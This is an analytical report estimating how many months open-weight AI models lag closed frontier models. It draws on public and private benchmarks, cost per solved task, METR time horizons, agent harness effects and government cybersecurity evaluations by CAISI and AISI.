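These delays include levels below a model's own score, so they can't be compared with the 64 days that Raschka measured for K3.1 Pro. One of Kimi K2.5's delays was ten months, on a private set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, although the model itself was less than ten months behind the frontier. The useful comparison is between public and private tests, since the analysts treated both in the same way.

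The lag has grown since DeepSeek-R1 in both groups. The groups share no benchmarks, so a flaw in one test is unlikely to have produced the trend. The size of the difference is less certain.

Developers themselves reported most of the scores on three older public tests and some of the scores on three others. Generous reporting would make the public lag too short if it came from open-weight developers and too long if it came from closed ones. Only six of the 17 benchmarks, three public and three private, had one independent party run every model in the same way.

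Evaluators had also not tested every model, so Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether an untested one would have reached a score first. The analysts overruled it in several cases, each time to keep a datapoint it had rejected. They published the justifications so others can check them, but a different judge would have kept a somewhat different set of datapoints.

The private tests also differ from the public ones in subject. All three benchmarks in the reasoning category, where open-weight models were furthest behind, are private. Part of the apparent effect of secrecy may therefore be a real weakness in reasoning.

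Finally, two of the private tests were not fully private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the ARC puzzles passed through closed companies' services whenever someone tested their models. If this raised closed models' scores, they reached the thresholds too early, and the lag measured on private tests is too long.

The analysts speculate that the lag is longer in real work than on private tests, because closed companies have more customers to learn from and pay less attention to benchmarks. The known errors mostly make the lag look too short on public tests and too long on private ones, so 6 to 8 months is a reasonable guess for the lag as the analysts measure it.

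Open-weight models did better in one controlled comparison that used unpublished questions. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) tested 20 models on 2,967 questions about companies' annual reports, giving every model the same excerpts. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88.4% correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 86.7% and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 83.5%, just above the 82.8% of human annotators. K2.6 made unsupported claims in only 0.13% of cases, against 2.3% for GPT-5.2. Opus 4.6 graded most of the answers, including its own, which may have helped the Claude models. Finding a revenue figure in a few pages is much easier than a long programming job, so open-weight models may be close to the frontier on work like this and well behind on harder work.

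### Degraded copies of open-weight models

A company that hosts an open-weight model may run it badly. Hosts often round the parameters more coarsely to save memory, which is called quantization. They can also make mistakes in the tokenizer or in the template that marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins.

Poor hosting affects private tests in particular. To keep their questions secret, Epoch AI, METR (a non-profit that measures how long a task AI models can complete) and the people who run WeirdML avoid Chinese developers' own services and use other hosts that promise not to store data. If such a host runs the model badly, the open-weight score will be too low and the estimated lag behind the frontier too long.

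The same model can behave differently on different hosts. *DiFR* (2025) sent the same 2,000 prompts to five public services running Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and found that the services varied substantially in how closely they followed the reference model. Some of the variation may be harmless, such as that caused by a different template. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found differences between hosting routes in long outputs, and recommends measuring the worst runs as well as the average, especially for long tasks.

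Customers can rarely detect the problem from answers alone. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that quantization is hard to detect by comparing outputs. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to each token works better, but the host has to disclose them. No one has measured how many months of lag bad hosting adds. For a buyer who plans to use the same host, the degraded score is still the relevant one, because it measures the model the buyer will get.

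### Votes, usage and surveys

Leaked test questions don't affect evidence from real use, but that evidence reflects price, convenience and taste as well as quality. Moonshot's Kimi K3 went straight to first place on Arena's front-end coding leaderboard when it launched in July 2026. Developers there see two models' versions of the same web page and vote for the better one without knowing which model made which. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports scores of 1,679 for K3, 1,631 for Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Arena uses Elo ratings, as in chess, so K3's 48-point lead means it should win about 57% of its matches against Fable 5.

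K3's lead was narrow and covers only how developers judge web pages. K3 came ninth on Arena's general text board, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. It solved about 39% of FrontierMath's hardest problems, far behind the closed leaders. On GDPval-AA, which compares models on professional tasks, Fable 5 led K3 by 92 points, which implies it would win about 63% of their matches.

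Usage figures come mostly from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) counted eight open-weight models among the top ten by tokens in August 2026. DeepSeek overtook Google by number of requests on August 3, after Google had led for 51 weeks. The Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* found that closed models had about 80% of OpenRouter usage and 96% of the revenue between May and September 2025, at six times the price of open models.

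Token share doesn't measure capability. An agent working through a large code base rereads files at every step and can use more tokens in an hour than a chat user does in a month, and companies give such bulk work to cheap models. A model that uses more tokens for the same answer also gains share. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume* reports that open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's own gateway rose from 11% in April 2026 to 36% in July, when their share of spending was nearly 9%. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) puts their token share on August 22 at 62%. Customers moved work to these models because they were good enough and cheap, not because the models had become five times as capable in four months.

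Both platforms also have an unusual set of customers. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market, and its customers want to compare models and prices.

Revenue share is harder to interpret. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that open models were 90% cheaper than closed models with the same measured intelligence. Nagle and Yue conclude that customers could save billions of dollars by switching to open models. But if public benchmarks overstate the quality of open-weight models, customers who choose closed models are paying partly for quality that the benchmarks miss. They are probably also paying for support, contracts and not having to switch.

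In May 2026, the research firm SlashData ran a survey for Mozilla of 1,494 developers who add AI to their applications. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 79% use open models, 71% use closed ones, and half use both. Of the developers who use open models, 51% have them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. Only 17% of developers named poor model performance as a problem with open models, while 27% named infrastructure costs. Developers who found open models too weak and never adopted them wouldn't appear in that 17%, so it doesn't show that open models are as good as closed ones. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

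### Cost per solved task

Companies charge by the token, but buyers want finished work. If a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, and the buyer tries again until the task is solved, then on average:

cost per solved task = cost per attempt / share of attempts that succeed

Suppose a job takes Claude Fable 5.2 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens. At $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, each attempt costs $1.60. Kimi K3.1 Pro charges a quarter as much per token, but if it needs four times as many tokens, its attempts also cost $1.60. If Fable succeeds on 80% of attempts and K3.1 Pro on 60%, the average cost per solved task is $2.00 with Fable and $2.67 with K3.1 Pro. If checking each attempt also takes $5 worth of someone's time, those costs rise to $8.25 and $11.00.

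The token counts and success rates here are invented, but a model with a lower list price can cost more to run. K3's list price was about 30% of Fable 5's, yet thezvi reports that K3 cost more on a set of word puzzles. If both were billed at list price, K3 must have used more than three times as many tokens as Fable 5.

Results on two programming benchmarks, DeepSWE and *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), show that the cheaper model can do better or worse than the more expensive one. In SWEeper-Bench, agents look for bugs in working software.

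| Benchmark | Model | Cost per attempt | Solved | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | GPT-5.5 | $5.80 | 70% | $8.29 |
| DeepSWE | Kimi K2.6 | $3.16 | 24% | $13.17 |
| SWEeper-Bench | Grok 4.6 | $6.41 | 59.0% | $10.86 |
| SWEeper-Bench | Qwen 3.8 Flash | $0.76 | 57.5% | $1.32 |

K2.6 cost about half as much as GPT-5.5 per attempt but over 50% more per solved task. Qwen 3.8 Flash solved nearly as many tasks as Grok 4.6 at an eighth of the cost, but took 102 minutes per attempt, compared with 12 for Grok. Counting failed attempts, Qwen took almost three hours per solved task and Grok about 21 minutes. Qwen is the better buy only if an hour's delay costs less than about $3.70, which is plausible for overnight jobs but not when a programmer is waiting.

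The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. But a model may fail a particular task every time, in which case retrying only adds to the cost.

### Testing a model on your own tasks

1. Collect 50 to 100 tasks from recent work that have never been online, including some that your current model fails. Write down what counts as solved before running anything.
2. Run every model in the same harness, at the effort setting you would use every day.
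3. Use the host you intend to buy from. Send some harmless tasks to the developer's own service as well, and suspect the host if the results differ clearly.
4. Change a detail in some tasks, such as a file name or a number, and check that the model follows the new version.
5. Run each task several times, and have someone grade the results without knowing which model produced them.
6. Ignore small differences. With 50 tasks and success rates around 60%, a gap of less than about 20 points could be chance.
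7. Record the tokens, money, waiting time and checking time for each attempt, and calculate the cost per solved task.
8. Keep the tasks private, and replace some of them before testing the next model.

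## Comparing models on long, multi-step tasks

A model's cost per solved task depends on how often it succeeds, and success rates fall as tasks get longer. Open-weight models probably trail the frontier by more on long tasks than on single questions, but there is little evidence. METR runs the best-known test of long tasks, and the latest open-weight model it has measured came out in November 2025.

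### Why small errors matter more on long tasks

An agent works in a loop, whereas an exam question takes one response. The agent reads its instructions, runs a command or opens a file, looks at the result and decides what to do next. It has to choose the right tool, remember what it found a hundred steps ago, and notice and fix problems. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* claims the model can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help.

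If every step has the same chance p of going right, and one uncorrected error ruins the task, the chance of finishing a task of n steps is pⁿ. Over 200 steps, a model that gets 99% of steps right finishes 13% of its tasks, and one that gets 99.5% right finishes 37%. Few people would notice the difference between these models in a short conversation.

A model that can correct itself does much better. If it repairs a share r of its errors, the chance of success becomes (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ:

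| Share of errors repaired | 99% per step, 200 steps | 99.5% per step, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 37% |
| Half | 37% | 61% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |

A model that makes twice as many errors but repairs half of them does as well as one that repairs none. But repairs take extra steps, which the formula leaves out.

Per-step errors compound, which widens the score gap on long tasks but doesn't by itself lengthen the lag in time. If closed models took four months to go from 99% to 99.5% reliability per step, an open-weight model at 99% is four months behind on both short and long tasks. The lag grows with task length only if open-weight models are especially weak at something long tasks require, such as recovering from errors.

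Real errors are also less random than the formula assumes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every step carried the same risk, tasks of similar length would have had similar success rates.

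Running a cheap model several times raises the chance of success. Two independent attempts at a 30% success rate give a 51% chance that at least one succeeds. A blogger writing as louismegatron argued from this that Chinese models could match most closed rivals on METR's tasks by running twice. After readers objected, he checked the results task by task and found that, beyond a certain length, Kimi K2 Thinking almost always failed tasks that closed models sometimes solved. More attempts would have helped little on those tasks. He still expects retries to help on tasks the model can sometimes solve.

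### METR's time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that METR predicts the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take skilled humans two hours, and the model usually finishes them much faster.

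METR's log lists two Qwen models, several versions of DeepSeek, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page compiling METR's older measurements, gives 50% time horizons for the Qwen and DeepSeek models but not for gpt-oss-120b or Kimi K2 Thinking. The figures in circulation for K2 Thinking, 58 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, are second-hand, so anyone relying on them should check them with METR.

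The lags below run from the first closed model in the compilation with at least the same horizon.

| Open-weight model | Released | 50% horizon | First closed model to reach it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 72B | June 7, 2024 | 2.2 min | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 451 days |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | September 19, 2024 | 5.2 min | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 555 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 26, 2024 | 18.5 min | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 189 days |
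| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | 26.9 min | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 (October 2024) | 90 days |
| DeepSeek-V3, March version | March 24, 2025 | 23.3 min | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 (October 2024) | 153 days |
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | May 28, 2025 | 32.2 min | o1 (December 2024) | 174 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | about 58 min | o3 (April 2025) | about 204 days |

K2 Thinking's lag is sensitive to small errors in its measured horizon. If its true horizon were two minutes lower, the comparison model would be Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025, 56 minutes), and the lag would be 255 days.

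Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimate is not very solid either. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the model solved about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, which suggests a horizon of more than an hour. Its estimate was 59 minutes because it solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. The post warns against drawing conclusions about open and closed models from so few tasks.

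### Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months

Mozilla fitted trend lines to METR's data for its September 2026 report. According to Tom's Hardware, closed models handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours, and open-weight models reach that level about 4.4 months later. The length of task that open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models.

If both trends continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones after roughly 11 months, in the summer of 2027. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling at the closed models' pace, and open-weight models are closing that gap by about 0.075 of a doubling per month.

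The same lines, extended backwards, give a lag of about 8.4 months when Kimi K2 Thinking came out, reasonably close to the 7 to 8 months in the table. They therefore imply that the lag halved between November 2025 and September 2026. METR's log, which runs to May 2026, lists no new open-weight model in that period. Unless Mozilla had other measurements, it estimated the current lag by extending the open-weight line from older models.

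The open-weight doubling time also depends heavily on the starting point. Horizons doubled every 3.6 months from Qwen 2 72B to K2 Thinking, but every 6.3 months from DeepSeek-V3 to K2 Thinking, which is slower than Mozilla's figure for closed models. Qwen 2 is a poor starting point because it was probably not the best open-weight model at the time. Epoch AI judged that DeepSeek-V2 had already matched GPT-4 by then, while Qwen 2's horizon was less than half of GPT-4's.

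The growth rate for closed models is uncertain too. METR (2026) estimated in January that horizons had doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023. With that figure in place of Mozilla's 5.5 months, open-weight models would need about three and a half years to catch up.

METR's tasks also become too easy for the best models. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a human eight hours or more. If the tasks can't measure further gains by the strongest closed models, the trend line for closed models flattens and the lag behind them looks shorter than it is. Estimates well below 16 hours are also rough. METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350. At Mozilla's rate of progress for closed models, that range spans a year.

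The 4.4-month estimate is plausible because Epoch AI's general index gives a similar lag, but the estimate adds little independent support for the index's figure. The two doubling rates are too uncertain to use for forecasting.

### Agent benchmarks from 2026

The company vals.ai runs every model through the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an earlier version of the command-line test. According to Tom's Hardware, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored within a point of Claude Opus 4.7, released about two months before it, and about four points behind Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 cost less than a fifth as much per test. By September 11, GPT-6 Astra led with 87.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 85.0%.

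Moonshot's own results on Terminal-Bench 4.0 look even better for open weights. According to news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, K3.1 Pro came just behind Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%) and well ahead of GPT-6 Astra (58.2%). Nobody had independently checked these figures when Moonshot published them, and K3.1 Pro appeared to know some of the hidden tests, which makes the figures harder to trust.

In *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. A grading program compares the agent's actions with those the task requires. The researchers machine-translated the tasks from English into ten languages and counted a task as solved if any of three attempts passed.

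| Model | Kind | English | Ten other languages | Search tasks (English) | Ambiguous tasks (English) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | closed | 82.7% | 73.6% | 95.6% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | closed | 68.4% | 58.5% | 92.4% | 41.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | open-weight | 66.5% | 54.2% | 94.3% | 42.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | open-weight | 63.3% | 51.4% | 85.6% | 36.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 62.2% | 53.4% | 86.9% | 44.4% |
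| Qwen 3.6 27B | open-weight | 62.2% | 50.2% | 79.4% | 30.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | open-weight | 56.6% | 38.2% | 86.2% | 23.1% |

K2.6 nearly matched Opus 4.7 at finding information but was 29 points behind on ambiguous requests. The other two closed models did about as badly as K2.6 on those requests, so the gap reflects Opus 4.7's strength more than a general advantage of closed models. The open-weight models lost more than the closed models outside English. Some of the loss comes from faulty translations in the test, which Caciolai and colleagues found accounted for about a third of Opus 4.7's loss.

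Open-weight models also differ a lot from one another. On one of the workplace tests in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, GLM-5.3 scored 21.4%, close to GPT-6.1 Sol's 22%. Kimi K3, from the developer that leads the general rankings of open-weight models, scored 13.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 6.9%. Surge AI sells training data to AI developers, and the ranking doesn't deserve much weight until other evaluators have repeated the test.

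### How the harness and the token budget change the ranking

Caciolai and colleagues ran six of their seven models in the OpenClaw harness. Kimi K2.6 scored near zero there because OpenClaw lost part of the model's reasoning and its tool calls, so they switched it to another harness, OpenCode, where it came third in English. If they had kept it in OpenClaw, it would have come last.

Using the same harness for every model makes the conditions equal but can handicap a model that works badly with it. METR instead tries each model on a small set of practice tasks and picks a harness that suits it, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. This comes closer to measuring each model's best performance, but the results then depend on how much effort the evaluator puts into each model.

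Some differences between harnesses are too small to matter. On CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, gpt-oss-120b scored 11.11% with one harness and 8.89% with another, according to *GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025)*. The benchmark has 45 tasks, so the gap between the two scores is one task.

Limits on text length can penalise open-weight models in particular. Caciolai and colleagues first limited their open-weight models to about 131,000 tokens per task. In Hindi, that cut off up to 44% of attempts, so they reran the ones that had failed for this reason with a higher limit. Time limits can have the same effect. In the bug-finding test described earlier, a one-hour limit would have stopped many of Qwen 3.8 Flash's attempts but almost none of those by the much faster Grok 4.6.

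Grading rules can also penalize agents for correcting their mistakes. The phone benchmark counts an agent's actions, so an agent that made a harmless mistake, fixed it and reached the right result could still fail. Such a test underrates models that are good at correcting their own mistakes.

### Whether the lag is longer on long tasks

The most direct comparison, METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), covers a single open-weight model. R1 did slightly better than o1-preview on general autonomy tasks, which put it about four months behind the frontier. On RE-Bench, a set of long research-engineering tasks, it was comparable to GPT-4o, released eight months before R1. The RE-Bench tasks also differ in subject from the general autonomy tasks, so R1 may have been weak at AI research rather than at long tasks.

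Time horizons also suggest that open models lag further on long tasks. Kimi K2 Thinking was 7 to 8 months behind on this measure, at a time when the average lag on Epoch AI's general index was 3.5 months. Epoch AI allows for noise, which shortens its lags (by about two months in its 2026 estimate), so the like-for-like difference is perhaps one to three months. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, summarises a similar finding from July 2026 that open models match closed ones on coding, instruction-following and general knowledge but trail on reasoning and complex agentic work.

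On Terminal-Bench 2.1, by contrast, GLM-5.2 was only about two months behind. But developers can practise on public tests like this one, while METR keeps its tasks private. It is therefore reasonable to guess that the lag is a month or two longer on long tasks, though the data don't rule out no extra lag.

A METR measurement of Kimi K3.1 Pro would be more informative than any trend line, but the model may already be too capable for METR's current tasks to measure well. METR added its warning about 16 hours in May 2026, when it measured an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. K3.1 Pro has since matched a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, on a general index. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

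## What government institutes found when they tested open-weight models

Government institutes have tested several open-weight models newer than any METR has measured. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has published assessments since 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public analysis of how far open-weight models lag the frontier in July 2026. The institutes' estimates of the lag range from four to eight months for models released in 2026. Much of the testing covers cybersecurity, where the same skills help both attackers and defenders.

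### CAISI's tests in 2025

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its May update and V3.1) with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost all 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

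One of the American models, gpt-oss, is open-weight. CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones, so its figures match the lag between open-weight and closed models only while the best American model is closed and the best Chinese one is open-weight. That has roughly held so far, but a strong American open-weight model such as Amazon Ergo would count on the American side.

CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month of its release. K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on mathematics competition problems, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%, but it trailed on tasks where it had to work as an agent. It solved 56.2% of SWE-bench Verified's programming tasks, against 66.7% for Opus 4, and 40.0% of the hacking puzzles in Cybench, against 73.5% for GPT-5. Opus 4 had come out in May, so K2 Thinking was at least five months behind on programming. CAISI called K2 Thinking only a modest improvement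 on DeepSeek V3.1.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026

CAISI published its assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro on May 1, a week after the model's release. It used nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To avoid testing a badly run copy, CAISI ran the weights on cloud processors with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA Diamond score to check that the model was working properly.

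CAISI used item response theory to combine the scores, applying it to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. On its scale, a 200-point lead roughly triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI judged V4 Pro similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

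### GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on short hacking tasks, July 2026

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out in June. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each task tests a particular security skill. The easiest suit a technically minded beginner, and the hardest, of which there are only eight, require over ten years' experience.

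GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February, at all four levels of difficulty, a lag of four months. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of five months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which used a different set of cybersecurity tests, also puts the model's cyber ability close to that of Opus 4.6. It puts the model's overall ability close to that of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, six months before GLM-5.2.

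AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so it concluded that the gap had narrowed. Those earlier figures come from internal tests that it did not publish in detail. AISI warns that the result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The lag measured at GLM-5.2's level does not reflect those jumps.

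### Why the lag was longer on a simulated network

AISI also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in cybersecurity. V4 Pro was therefore at least seven months behind on this test, so AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months slightly understates its lag.

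A model that fails one short task can still solve the next, but the steps on the network are largely sequential, so one obstacle can stop a run. TechInformed notes that later steps also require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 20 is much more than twice as hard as reaching step 10.

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Until then it lagged by four months, the same as on the short tasks. Because it fell short of Opus 4.6, it was compared with the next model down, Opus 4.5, which is about ten weeks older. Much of the extra lag on this network therefore comes from one obstacle and the time between Anthropic's releases.

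AISI treats the comparison as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks, although its other networks gave broadly similar results. It also can't tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked the security skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long plan. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Jack Clark favours a broader explanation, that open-weight models can look strong but sometimes generalise less well than closed ones. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, and AISI's data can't be used to tell whether he is right.

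### Kimi K3, July 2026

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together between its launch on July 16 and the release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that K3 reached step 17 on average on the simulated network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed every step in one of ten runs, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven.

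The institutes also used ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. A model's score depends on how far it gets towards a fully working attack on each flaw. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, which the strongest American models reached on an average of 20 tasks.

The institutes did not estimate the lag in months and called the result preliminary. Because of how K3 was hosted, they could run only some of their tests, and K3's overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench. The test network also has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. K3's one complete run shows that it can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access, but not that it could get through a well-run company's defences.

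### GLM-5.3, August to October 2026

Z.ai considered GLM-5.3 so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to do safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In an assessment published on September 17, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far and about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

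Epoch AI's cybersecurity index gives a longer lag for the same model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 scores where closed models stood 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch AI published its figure a month after CAISI, which may explain some of the difference. The choice of tests probably explains more, because GLM-5.3's results vary a lot between types of task. Anthropic found that it produced working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, close to the 14% for Claude Mythos. On longer attacks, the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical test.

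Japan's AI Safety Institute showed that such a test can easily go wrong. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 at first scored 0.61 out of 16 on ExploitBench, below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The institute found that GLM-5.3 had never submitted its work for grading on 32 of the 41 tasks. After the institute changed three harness settings that controlled how the model's earlier reasoning was passed back to it, GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 and GLM-5.2 scored 3.37.

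Claude Opus 4.8's score of 5.22 is the same as in the institute's earlier test and was apparently obtained without the new settings, so GLM-5.3's lead may be overstated. The flaws are also publicly known, and their fixes may have been in GLM-5.3's training data. CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 is about 9.8, but CAISI kept the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese institute ran only one.

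The table gives each lag as the evaluator published it, except V4 Pro's lag on the simulated network, which is derived from AISI's comparison with Sonnet 4.5.

| Model | Evaluator | Published (2026) | Overall lag | Cybersecurity lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | May | about 8 months | not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | July | not tested | 5 months on short tasks, at least 7 on the network |
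| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | July | about 6 months | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | July | not tested | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on the network |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, in The Straits Times | September | not given | about 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, Epoch AI | October | not tested | 6 to 7 months |

No government assessment of Kimi K3.1 Pro or Amazon Ergo seems to have appeared by early December. Epoch AI had listed no test of either by late November, but Ergo had not yet been released. It is especially hard to guess how K3.1 Pro compares with frontier models in cybersecurity, because Moonshot removed hacking data from its training.

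### The dispute over CAISI's eight months

CAISI and DeepSeek differ by six months on V4 Pro, and three of CAISI's nine tests account for most of the disagreement.

| Benchmark | Subject | Access to questions | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking puzzles | public | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench | rewriting programs in another language | private | 78% | 60% | 44% |
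| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract puzzles | semi-private | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing software | public | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | science problems | public | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | science questions | public | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | mathematics | public | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | mathematics | public | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | mathematics | public | 99% | 94% | 96% |

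On the bottom six tests, V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 or trails it by at most five points, much as DeepSeek claimed. On the top three, it trails by 14 to 17 points. CAISI weights the five fields equally, so those three tests make up about half the total weight.

CAISI has good reasons for relying on these benchmarks. It committed to its full set of benchmarks in advance, so it did not choose any of them because V4 Pro did badly on them. The mathematics tests could hardly have shown a gap, because every model in the assessment scored at least 90%. Developers cannot train on PortBench, because CAISI has never published it.

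But outsiders cannot check a private test either, and CAISI built both PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. V4 Pro's 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond is an estimate from some of the puzzles. The ARC puzzles are only semi-private, and CAISI's token limits on agent tasks may have lowered V4 Pro's scores. GPQA Diamond is a question-and-answer test, so reproducing DeepSeek's score on it would not reveal a harness fault like the one in Japan.

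CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 shows how sensitive these figures are. GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 Pro on each of the seven non-cybersecurity tests used for both, yet CAISI estimated that it was six months behind the frontier and V4 Pro eight. Between the two assessments, CAISI had added ExploitBench and dropped the abstract puzzles. Its estimates are probably uncertain by a couple of months in either direction.

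Epoch AI's average lag of four months and CAISI's estimate of eight, published the same month, are closer than they seem. Without its allowance for noise, Epoch AI's estimate is six months. A different choice of tests could explain about two months of difference, especially since open-weight models tend to trail by more on private tests. Six to eight months is a fair estimate of V4 Pro's lag in general ability.

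The cost comparisons depend on which closed model CAISI chooses. In 2025 it found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In 2026 it looked for American models that performed about as well as V4 Pro on public tests and cost at most slightly more per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. AISI instead compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5 and estimated costs of $0.28 per task for V4 Pro and $12.50 for Opus 4.5. Both institutes counted only tasks that both models solved, so neither V4 Pro comparison includes the cost of failed attempts.

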